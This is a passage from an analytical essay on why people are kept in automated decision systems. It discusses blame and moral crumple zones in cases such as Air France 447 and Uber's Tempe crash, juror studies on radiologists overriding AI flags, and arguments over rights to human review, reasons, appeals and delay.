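Simulated failures can also help operators decide whether the person is still needed. Suppose a fleet of delivery vehicles has 100 failures in a million hours of driving, and the vehicles detect 90 of them and stop safely. In the other ten, no alarm sounds, and an attendant would have to notice the problem unaided. If attendants would prevent accidents in three of those ten cases, they are worth having on safety grounds only if they cause fewer than three accidents in the same million hours by taking over when nothing was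 wrong.

Even if attendants caused no accidents, preventing those three would take a million hours of work, or 1,000 people for a year. That might be worthwhile if each accident would kill somebody, but not if the vehicles are small and slow and usually hit a kerb. The company could instead spend the money on detecting more of the ten silent failures, as Boeing did when it added a second sensor to MCAS. An airliner over the ocean can't stop safely, so a pilot may be worth keeping even if they would succeed only half the time.

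## People kept to answer for the outcome

When a human backup fails to take over in time, that person is the obvious one to answer for it. Some people are kept in automated decisions largely for this purpose, and there is a respectable case for having them. Someone who loses a relative, a benefit or their liberty to a bad decision needs a person to question. An employer needs a person to discipline and a court needs a person to hold liable, because software can't lose its licence or go to prison. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of blame in automated aviation, do not want to hold machines accountable and treat software as an extension of the people who designed it.

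The prospect of answering for a mistake should also make people careful, but only if care makes a difference. Suppose an accident would cost the responsible person a penalty P, extra care would lower the chance of an accident by d, and taking that care costs them effort worth C. Somebody who weighs only these things will take the extra care if:

d × P > C

If a week of closer attention lowers the chance of an accident by one in a thousand, and the penalty is as bad for the operator as losing $100,000, the attention is worth $100 to the operator. If the operator's controls do not work, closer attention does not lower the chance at all, so even an enormous penalty prevents no accidents, though it may discourage people from applying for the job. If a manager could lower the risk ten times as much by hiring a second operator, a penalty on the manager may do more good than one on the operator.

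### When blame is fair

Blame is usually fair only if the person had the power to change the outcome, the information to see that it needed changing, the judgment to know what to do, and enough time to do it. The motor-vehicle clerk who can only repeat what the computer allows cannot change the outcome. Cigna's doctors could presumably have approved a claim, but if their former colleagues are right, they had neither the patient's records nor the time to read them. A trainee may have the power, information, and time but lack the judgment to know what to do.

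People sometimes lack one of these things by choice. A driver looking at a phone has no information about the road, but could get it by looking up. A better test is therefore what the person would have known and been able to do if they had done the job about as well as most competent people do. Someone who knowingly accepts an impossible job is also partly to blame. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds knows how little checking has gone into them, and can probably better afford to refuse than a clerk on a low wage.

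American aviation law makes the pilot in command both "directly responsible for" the operation of an aircraft and "the final authority" over it. Software now does much of the flying, but Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that responsibility has not moved with the control.

### Crumple zones and sponges

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, an operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The system's design can put the operator in that position whether or not anybody intended it, so the term means more than scapegoating. Elish and Hwang describe a similar idea, the "liability sponge," with more emphasis on the law. The operator takes on liability for actions that were spread across the whole system.

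The rules for certifying autopilots show how this can happen without malice. US guidance from 2011 requires an autopilot to allow the pilot three seconds to respond to a malfunction while climbing, cruising or descending, and one second during manoeuvres or an approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies supporting those times. An autopilot that gives the pilot the specified time has worked correctly under the certification rules, so if the plane then crashes, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot.

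Something like this happened to the crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The remedy was to push the nose down, but the angle had become so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, making the correct action seem wrong. Neither of the two pilots at the controls could feel what the other was doing.

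The crew had a little over four minutes in which they could have saved the plane, but their information was misleading, and the two junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses. French investigators described a combination of causes, while American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones.

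At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators had hours to respond, but they had to infer the reactor's water level from a tank that stayed full while cooling water escaped through a jammed valve. Thinking there was too much water, they turned off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

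Courts have often treated pilots similarly. In one case that Elish and Hwang describe, the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally turned off the autopilot with an unguarded switch before the plane hit a mountain. The court found for the autopilot's manufacturer because its manual had warned about the switch. In another case, the court held a pilot responsible for not using the autopilot. Under the general rule, pilots are responsible whether or not they use the autopilot, even if it gives them faulty information.

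Missing evidence may explain part of this pattern better than attitudes to machines do. A crash usually destroys any evidence that the autopilot malfunctioned. An aircraft manufacturer did lose a case in which such evidence survived. Pilots also did not absorb all the liability, because injured passengers usually sued the airline instead. The airline could end up paying while the pilot took the public blame and perhaps lost their career.

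Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a fault in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses. If a technician typed a certain series of commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose while indicating that it had not, so the technician delivered another. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer when the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. She expects crumple zones to form mainly just after a highly publicised accident, so officials have good reason to say very little in the first week.

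### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the last few seconds. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

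| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg, but takes her for a vehicle and later for an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have Herzberg in view |
| About 2 | Last chance to stop in time by braking as hard as possible |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent, but leaves the response to Vasquez |
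| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer |

Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. Records showed that her personal phone was streaming a television programme throughout. But her lawyers later said the programme was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone on her knee, which showed a messaging program that Uber's employees used, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If that is right, Uber also contributed to the distraction.

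The company had already removed several other protections. Uber had turned off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, because Uber's radar might interfere with Volvo's. Later simulations and track tests suggested that Volvo's system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber's own software braked hard in an emergency only if doing so could avoid the collision altogether. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed Vasquez's.

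The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, calls this ranking surprising because the investigators accepted that people are very bad at monitoring automation. The ranking also affected how others described the crash. NHPR reported that the agency had found Vasquez's inattention to be "the main cause", which sounds much more like blame than "probable cause" does.

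Prosecutors treated the driver and the company differently. Elish recounts that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County attorney. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without giving reasons, and sent the case back for a decision about the driver. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019).

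According to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that with only one employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

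Vasquez is a less convincing example of a moral crumple zone than the Air France pilots. She had working controls and a clear view, and her training had covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. That is a short time, since drivers in experiments take an average of 2.7 seconds to regain control, but most people who were watching the road would probably have avoided the collision or at least slowed the car. Vasquez was also streaming television during her night shift, which goes beyond ordinary inattention from boredom.

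But the investigators also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, and any manager could have predicted that some of them would look at their phones. Only the company could have made the changes that followed. It put a second operator back in the car, installed a camera system that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds, and left Volvo's braking on. Although it was reasonable to blame Vasquez, she should not have been treated as the only person accountable.

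### The Florida verdict

A Florida jury divided the blame for another crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

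In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it.

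Tesla has appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. That would be about $128 million on the figures above. A coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also supports Tesla, objecting that the verdict would create a duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. The case was still pending in July, according to U.S. Chamber (2026), so the verdict is not yet a secure precedent.

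Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, and stresses that the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. But McGee's share of the fault does not determine how badly Tesla behaved. McGee's carelessness affected one journey, while a flaw in Autopilot, or in how Tesla presented it, could affect every car that has it. A company that is one-third responsible for each of many crashes may be more to blame overall than any one of the drivers.

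The Florida verdict came from a civil jury, which can assign each party a percentage of the fault, while a criminal court has to find each defendant guilty or not guilty. Uber settled, so no jury decided its share. Prosecutors have also charged Tesla drivers, including one accused of manslaughter in 2022 after a car on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people. The Florida verdict therefore shows that a civil court can also hold the designer liable, but it doesn't show that the law has stopped blaming drivers.

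Tesla has sometimes designed its cars in ways that invite the driver to take responsibility. Elish notes that in 2015 the company proposed having drivers approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal. Tesla could then say that the driver had chosen to change lanes, whether or not the driver had checked the mirror. Google, by contrast, stopped relying on people to take over in the hardest situations because it had decided that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing over control.

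### When disagreeing with the machine looks like negligence

Doctors can expect blame of a different kind, because their machines leave a record of what they advised. Two experiments with mock jurors, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises, suggest how a jury might use that record. In the first, which appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and whose patient was suing:

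| What the mock jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but ignoring an AI flag raised the share of jurors siding with the patient by almost 17 percentage points. This is partly reasonable, since the flag gave the radiologist extra information. The jurors' response to the false alarms is odder. If half of the flags are false, a flag still means an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to look again. Jurors told about the false alarms should therefore still have been harsher on the radiologist than those who read about no AI. They were, if anything, more lenient, although with 652 people split among at least three versions, a gap of 7.5 points could easily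 be chance.

In the second experiment, published in Nature Health in 2026, about 75 percent of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag. That fell to 53 percent when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the flag. This gives hospitals a legal reason to have doctors record their own reading first, which could also keep the doctors from anchoring on the AI's result. But participants may have been giving credit for the extra effort of reading twice, rather than for the independence of the first reading. Reading about a case is also very different from sitting through a trial, so neither experiment can be used to predict what a real jury would do.

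A doctor who hears about these results could conclude that dismissing a flag is dangerous. The doctor then has a reason to agree with the machine even when it is probably wrong. Call the chance that a flag is right p, the blame for dismissing a correct flag M, and the blame for following a false one F. A doctor who only wants to avoid blame will follow the flag whenever:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor would be blamed 49 times as much for dismissing a correct flag as for following a false one. A doctor who wants to minimize blame will then follow any flag with more than a 2 percent chance of being right. But if a missed finding is only nine times as bad for the patient as a needless test, following a flag makes sense for the patient only when that chance is above 10 percent. For 1,000 flags that each have a 5 percent chance of being right, following them all means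 950 needless tests. Dismissing them all means 50 missed findings, which do as much harm as 450 needless tests. Following them all therefore does about twice as much harm to patients, even though it makes the doctor look more responsible.

Fear of blame can push reviewers to agree or disagree with the software, depending on which mistakes lead to complaints. A radiologist who orders a test after the software has found nothing risks little if the test is clear, so fear of blame might encourage them to order it. A claims reviewer at an insurer may worry more about working slowly than about wrongly denying a claim, since few patients appeal. Where the fear favours agreement, holding reviewers responsible can lead them to catch fewer of the software's errors.

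It is not clear how many doctors behave like this, because the experiments measured jurors' opinions rather than radiologists' decisions. The closest evidence is Albright's study of bail judges, who seemed to use lenient recommendations to protect themselves from blame. Doctors have at least as much reason to want that protection, but they also have colleagues, patients and professional pride to consider. Judging by the NEJM AI results, a court could weaken the pressure by letting jurors hear how often the machine raises false alarms.

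### Who else could answer

The most direct alternative is to hold the developer or the company that runs the system liable, because they can redesign it. Elish and Hwang want the designers of the software and its control interface to be held accountable also, and Utah's draft rules would let patients sue whoever controls a medical AI system that acts before a clinician reviews its decision. The injured person would still have to prove what the software did. In *Nelson v. American Airlines*, where a passenger was hurt when an autopilot malfunctioned, a California appeals court instead required the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. That seems sensible where the company holds the evidence.

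Company liability has drawbacks as well. If the company pays for everything, the operator has less to lose by looking away, although the company can still dismiss them. Crootof and colleagues list liability rules both among the laws that encourage organisations to include a person and among those that discourage it. A company might add a person in the hope of sharing the blame, or remove one whose mistakes it would have to pay for. Dividing liability, as the Florida jury did, keeps some pressure on both parties, but it can also lead to a seven-year dispute between them.

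Another possibility is to make a named senior officer answer for the system. A director can hire a second operator or delay a launch, unlike the person in the driver's seat. But a senior title does not guarantee the necessary power or knowledge. According to the NTSB, Uber's self-driving division had given the duties of a safety manager to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. An officer like that could easily end up taking the blame for failures they were not equipped to prevent. The officer needs to understand the system, have a budget, and be able to stop the system without asking people whose bonuses depend on keeping it running. After the crash, Uber set up a separate safety department under people with more than 20 years' experience.

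Decision logs make it harder to blame the wrong person, though they do not make anybody responsible. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed that she had not. Logs can also be misleading. The car's forward-facing video made the road look very dark, but investigators at the site found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her. Polk also concluded that the video probably did not show events accurately, and asked for an expert analysis.

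A log of the final seconds also tends to make the operator look like the main cause, because the operator is the one acting in those seconds. The decisions to turn off Volvo's braking and remove the second operator came earlier. A useful log would record who made such decisions, what risks they knew about and who objected. Someone outside the company should be able to read it, since the company has the most to gain if embarrassing entries go missing.

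### Testing whether responsibility follows control

Responsibility follows control if the people who face consequences are the ones who could have prevented the failure. An investigator can check this by listing the changes that might have prevented an accident or made it less severe, and then asking who could have made them. For Tempe, the list might look like this:

| Change | Who could have made it |
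|---|---|
| Watching the road | Vasquez |
| Leaving Volvo's emergency braking on | Uber |
| Letting Uber's software brake to soften a collision | Uber |
| Keeping a second operator | Uber |
| Checking the recordings of operators | Uber |
| Reviewing safety plans before allowing tests | Arizona |
| Using the crosswalk | Herzberg |

The importance of each change depends on how much it would have lowered the risk, how much money or effort it would have taken, and whether the person who could have made it knew enough at the time. The number of rows is a poor measure because splitting one row into three would change it. Even so, the list is hard to reconcile with a criminal case against Vasquez alone.

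Putting other people in the same position makes it easier to test whether blaming an individual is fair. An employer can recreate the accident in a simulator, as a surprise test of the kind described earlier, and see how many of 20 trained operators avoid the collision. If 19 do, it is reasonable to ask the one who fails to explain why. If only four do, a replacement for the dismissed operator would probably have the same accident.

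An organisation can sample cases in which a reviewer objected, before an accident happens, and find out whether the objection changed anything and what happened to the reviewer afterwards. A hospital that says its radiologists have the final word should be able to find some who reasonably dismissed a flag and suffered no consequences. Researchers could also repeat the mock-juror experiments with the same injury but give the radiologist less time or no authority to change the report. If jurors blamed the powerless radiologist just as much, a hospital would have good reason to worry about who would be blamed in a real trial.

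If managers respond to every smaller failure by disciplining the operator, and never change the equipment or the staffing, they are treating the operator as the only part of the system that can be at fault. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's self-driving division caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, and in the middle of that period it took the second operator out of the cars.

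## People kept to give reasons, hear objections and slow decisions down

Some automated decisions keep a person involved for the sake of the people affected, who may want an explanation, a hearing or time to object. Someone refused a loan, for example, may want to know why, and disciplining an operator does little to help them. These purposes can justify keeping a person even if the decisions get no more accurate. They might even justify slightly worse decisions, but someone then has to set a limit on how much worse.

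### Whether a machine's decision is disrespectful in itself

The legal scholar Lee Bygrave traces Europe's limits on automated decisions to a fear of treating people as objects. A program that rejects a loan application deals only with what Bygrave calls the applicant's "data shadow", the image of them in records. On the strong version of this view, letting a machine make an important decision about a person is disrespectful, however good the decision is.

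Very little human involvement would satisfy the strong view, which holds that having a human decision-maker is enough to treat people with respect. It implies that Cigna's doctors respected patients when they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, which few people would accept. A defender can add that the person must pay attention and think about the case, but this comes close to the weaker view, that a person matters because they listen, explain and adapt. We can then ask whether human reviewers do those things, and whether a machine could.

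Zarsky (2017), in *Incompatible*, objects that the European approach to automated decisions does not fit with the analysis of very large data sets, and so gives up some of the benefits of that analysis. Zarsky had earlier called the strong view "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". Someone who holds that view can accept losing those benefits, much as people insist on a trial for a thief caught on camera. The charge of anachronism is harder to answer, because public attitudes may change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for decisions by AI. If people stop feeling insulted when machines make decisions about them, a dignity claim based on that insult will weaken.

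Solove and Matsumi (2024) defend human judgment on grounds that depend less on feelings of insult. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Automation also favours whatever is easy to count, which can change what is being decided. A parole board might once have considered whether a prisoner had changed, while a program calculates a score from age and past convictions. A board member who only checks that score is still not considering whether the prisoner has changed. Solove and Matsumi acknowledge that people often review algorithms badly, so their argument supports letting people decide rather than adding them as reviewers.

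Respect can also depend on how people learn of a decision. In one case that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe, a family was upset that a human doctor had appeared on a robot's video screen to say that a patient was dying. Nobody seems to have disputed the prognosis. A person who delivers such news in the room needs time and kindness, but doesn't need the power to change the prediction.

### Judges who could stand trial

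In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) look for a reason to keep human judges even if machines become better at judging. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be subject to the same kind of decisions themselves. A juror who convicts somebody of theft could one day be the defendant. That possibility encourages the juror to think "there but for the grace of God", and it makes the verdict a case of citizens governing themselves. A machine does not face that possibility, so they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants.

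This argument requires that the person who could face such a judgment actually make the decision, so a judge who signs whatever sentence the software proposes would not satisfy it. The argument also seems to fit juries better than professional judges, because a well-paid judge could in principle face a shoplifting charge but probably won't.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that exchanging roles is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. For instance, if the aim is to prevent sentences that nobody would accept for themselves, citizens, any of whom could face trial, might set the software's limits in advance.

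*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that mercy is possible because the judge and the person being judged could exchange roles, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. A program could shorten one prison sentence in twenty, and those prisoners would go home just as early as if a judge had shown them mercy. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably reply that the program was only applying a rule. The disagreement is then about whether mercy is valuable because it shortens the sentence or because somebody chose to grant it. Human mercy can also be uneven, as the racial gap in Virginia's sentencing suggests.

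Woods counts the whole argument as an example of bias against machines, noting that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson set out to "rationalize" an intuition and accept that human judges may make decisions less accurate and consistent. Woods also describes experiments in which people chose a human over an algorithm that was better on average, because only the human seemed to offer a chance of a perfect answer, and calls this gambling. The gamble may be sensible for a defendant facing prison under the algorithm's decision, but a legislature has to consider all defendants, including those it would harm.

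### A better machine instead of a person

In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human judgment, which found them far less often. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) gives this as one example of the demand for human decisions. Another is the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost a chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it.

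Huq considers four grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the complaint that machines neither reason nor consider individuals, and wider harms to society. Huq concludes that none of them supports such a right, and argues instead for a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce, with protections for due process, privacy and equality.

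A program is calibrated, in the narrow statistical sense, if its probabilities match what happens. Of the people it gives a 20 percent chance of missing a court date, about 20 percent miss one. Huq wants more than this, but the narrow sense is enough to show why some people still need a hearing. If a calibrated program gives each of 100 claimants a 90 percent chance of having committed fraud, about ten of them are innocent. Those ten still need somebody to hear them, even though the program has made no statistical error.

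Huq's proposal is limited to decisions that the state makes in large numbers, with enough past data to make predictions, such as those about welfare, hiring and bail. It excludes most trials, and Huq would keep machines away from ethical and other morally charged judgments. Huq therefore disagrees with Brennan-Marquez and Henderson less than the papers' titles suggest. Sentencing is probably the hardest case, because a judge both predicts what an offender will do and decides what punishment they deserve.

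In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) assessed the European version of this right against its purposes, from accuracy to dignity, and concluded that it "has failed on all counts". Adam-Prassl would replace the general right to a human in the loop with human involvement "before, after, and above the loop". People might, for instance, set the rules before cases arise, hear challenges afterwards and supervise the whole system.

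### Giving reasons

A bank employee who can see that an applicant's debts were too high can tell the applicant so, even if only the software can approve the loan. The employee should at least be able to refer the case to someone with more authority, because an honest explanation will sometimes reveal a mistake.

An employee who can't see why the software rejected an application can still give reasons. They can notice a missed payment in the file and blame it, whether or not it affected the decision. If it didn't, the applicant may spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

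Woods objects that critics demand explanations from machines that they don't demand from people. Officials refuse visas without giving reasons, and judges issue summary orders. When people do explain themselves, they may be inventing a justification after the fact or hiding a prejudice. This is a good argument against accepting human explanations on trust, but it doesn't show that anybody should be denied an explanation.

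Requiring reasons for both human and automated decisions would remove the double standard. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) proposes that British lenders should have to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person, a machine or some combination made the decision. American lenders must already give specific reasons. Oxford Law Blogs also argues that lenders who know they must explain themselves will be less inclined to discriminate. The proposal doesn't require a human to give the reasons. A person may still help an applicant who doesn't understand them, but that is a different job from making the decision.

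An organisation can test whether its reasons are true by changing the facts they mention. If a letter gives low income and high debt as the reasons for a refusal, the bank can run the application again with a higher income and lower debt. Both facts need to change together, because either might have been enough for a refusal. If the software still refuses, the letter left out something important. To test a human decision-maker's reasons, the bank could give similar officers matched files that differ only in the facts given as reasons. The bank could also ask applicants who have read the letter what they would need to change, since a true explanation is of little use if they don't understand it.

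Giving people reasons may not be enough to change their result. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* concludes that people need explanations to contest automated decisions, but that explanations are insufficient without genuine human oversight and a right to challenge.

### Hearing an appeal

Somebody who hears an appeal needs enough insight to tell whether the applicant's new document matters, and the power to change the decision if it does. They also need some independence, which the second Cigna doctor in Nick van Terheyden's case presumably lacked.

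An appeal has one clear advantage over routine review, because the person affected can supply facts the machine never had. But only some people appeal. When the pandemic led the International Baccalaureate to cancel its final exams in 2020, it estimated grades for about 175,000 students, partly from their schools' past results. Students could not appeal the predicted elements. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq warns that individual appeals could have made such a system less fair, since wealthier families are more likely to use them and students don't appeal grades that are too high.

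Suppose a program sets grades for 10,000 students, half of them from wealthier families. In each half, 250 grades are too low and 250 are too high. Among students whose grades are too low, 40 percent of the wealthier ones and 10 percent of the poorer ones appeal. Among students whose grades are correct, 10 percent of the wealthier ones and 2 percent of the poorer ones appeal. Reviewers raise 80 percent of the appealed grades that are too low, but also 20 percent of those that are correct.

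| | Wealthier students | Poorer students |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against a grade that was too low | 100 | 25 |
| Appeals against a correct grade | 450 | 90 |
| Grades rightly raised | 80 | 20 |
| Grades wrongly raised | 90 | 18 |
| Grades still too low | 170 | 230 |

The appeals correct 100 wrong grades but make 108 correct ones wrong, so the total number of wrong grades rises from 1,000 to 1,008. If the panel wrongly raised only 5 percent of the correct grades, the total would fall to 927. The poorer students would still have 230 grades that were too low, compared with 170 for the wealthier ones.

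Huq would rather have regulators or an ombudsman audit the whole system, asking how many errors it makes, who suffers from them and whether the designers could have done better. An audit would have suited Michigan, where the agency's income from fraud penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million under MIDAS and individual claimants would have struggled to see the pattern. But an audit might have taken years to help Taylor, who needed housing. There seems to be no good reason to choose between audits and individual review. Auditors can also refer the wrong decisions they find for review, including those that nobody appealed.

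The share of appeals that succeed is as hard to interpret as an override rate. In the example, more than half of the successful appeals are mistakes, even though the 31 percent success rate (208 of 665) could suggest that the panel listens to objections. An independent team could check how well a panel decides by deciding a random sample of the appealed cases again, along with some that nobody appealed. The organisation could also submit a few test appeals, without telling the panel, that contain a new fact that ought to change the result, to check whether the hearing is more than a formality.

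### Feeling fairly treated

People often prefer a human decision. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, mentions research on a "human-AI fairness gap", in which people see human judges as fairer than AI ones. Woods describes studies in which patients preferred a human provider, and were willing to pay much more for one, even after hearing that the machine was more effective.

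Martin and Waldman, in *Governing Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), found that people considered a decision less legitimate the larger AI's role in it. But it mattered far more whether the data was collected for that particular decision or compiled by a third party. An agency worried about its legitimacy might therefore do better to stop buying data than to hire a reviewer.

People could prefer a human for several reasons, and not all of them support keeping one. Some want a say in what happens to them, which a person with real power over the decision can give them. Others don't know how well the algorithm performs, or forgive human errors more readily than a machine's. In those last two cases, keeping a person may please people but give them worse decisions. Woods accepts that a human doctor could be a net benefit for patients who feel respected, but cites evidence that doctors' biases make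 them worse than algorithms at diagnosing underserved groups.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues suggest that people may instead want full automation in a high-stakes lottery, because nobody's opinion of who deserves to win should affect it. An official who could adjust the result out of sympathy for disappointed losers would make the draw less fair.

An experiment could separate feeling heard from getting a real hearing by having applicants meet equally polite and attentive officers, only some of whom can change the result. If both groups are equally satisfied, a satisfaction survey can't show whether anyone got a real hearing. The researchers could then tell the applicants how much power their officer had and ask again. If satisfaction falls sharply among those who met a powerless officer, it depended on the mistaken belief that the officer could change the result.

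### Deliberate delay

A telemarketer who has to pay somebody to make each call makes fewer calls than one with a machine, so fewer people have to answer the phone. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe laws against automated calls as restoring this friction. Requiring a person to approve each trade would similarly slow trading, and might give traders time to notice that prices were falling because of a software fault. It would also favour slower traders over faster ones and hurt anybody who urgently needed to sell.

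The benefits of delay depend on what happens in the meantime. If a website waits before removing a post, the author has time to object, but if the post is somebody's private photograph, every hour it stays up does more harm. Delay therefore makes most sense when the decision is hard to reverse and waiting does little harm.

People are an unreliable source of friction, because an employer can make them hurry. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each removal can approve 840 in a seven-hour day. At the pace of Cigna's doctors, the same reviewer could approve 21,000, and most of the friction would be gone. A rule that no removal takes effect for 24 hours, or that the site may remove at most 840 posts a day, would be more reliable. It would also be cheaper, and nobody would have to spend the day approving removals.

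A timer is enough to give people time to object, and a cap on the number of decisions is enough to limit the damage a faulty system does before somebody notices. A person is worth adding when somebody has to act during the delay, for example to read objections or let urgent cases through. That person needs the power to stop or release a decision as well as delay it.

A waiting period can give people less time to object than its length suggests. Suppose an agency waits 30 days before cutting off a benefit, but its letter takes 12 days to arrive and the claimant opens it eight days later. The claimant then has ten days to object. A longer deadline would not have given any more time to Michigan claimants who never saw their questionnaires. An agency should measure the time between a person learning of a decision and the decision taking effect. It should also count how many people object in that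 time and how many objections are settled before any harm is done.

Some delays don't give anyone time to review a decision or object to it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that designers sometimes add a pause to make an instant calculation look like careful thought, because users may not trust an answer that comes too quickly.

### People who are only there for show

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues separate the question of whether a person influences a decision from the question of whether one appears to. This gives four combinations:

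| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to** | A traditional court hearing | A clerk who cannot depart from the computer's answer |
| **No person appears to** | A "self-driving" delivery robot that workers steer from another country | An openly automated lottery |

They call the clerk's case "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that imitate an older object, like the shutter click on a phone camera.

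The opposite case, "faux automation", in which people do work that appears automated, misdirects complaints. Users of a social network may blame an algorithm when a tired moderator removed their post, and demand more human review even though human review caused the problem. Faux automation can also hide who sees users' information. Customers of Expensify, an expense-report app, thought software was reading their receipts, but the company was paying online workers to transcribe some of them.

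Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) modelled the title of *Humanwashing* on "greenwashing". The term means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look good without revealing its drawbacks. They advise readers to ask what effect the person in the loop has on decisions and whether there is evidence of it. If the person has no evident effect, they write, it is probably humanwashing. They also want researchers to survey how often people override AI systems and to watch those people at work.

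That test is a little too strict for these purposes. An employee who explains refusals accurately may never change one, and a nurse who sits with a patient after a grave prognosis has no effect on the prediction. Neither deceives anyone unless the organisation implies that they can do more. A fairer test is to compare what the public believes the person can do with what the person does. An agency could ask applicants, as they leave, whether the official they met had the power to change the decision. If 70 percent say yes and the officials had no such power, the agency is misleading most applicants, even if every official was honest and kind.

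The cheapest remedy is to tell people at the start what the official can and can't do. A letter or a sign at the counter could say that the official can explain the decision and correct a wrong address, but only the appeals office can change the result. It could also give that office's phone number.

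## What the law counts as human review

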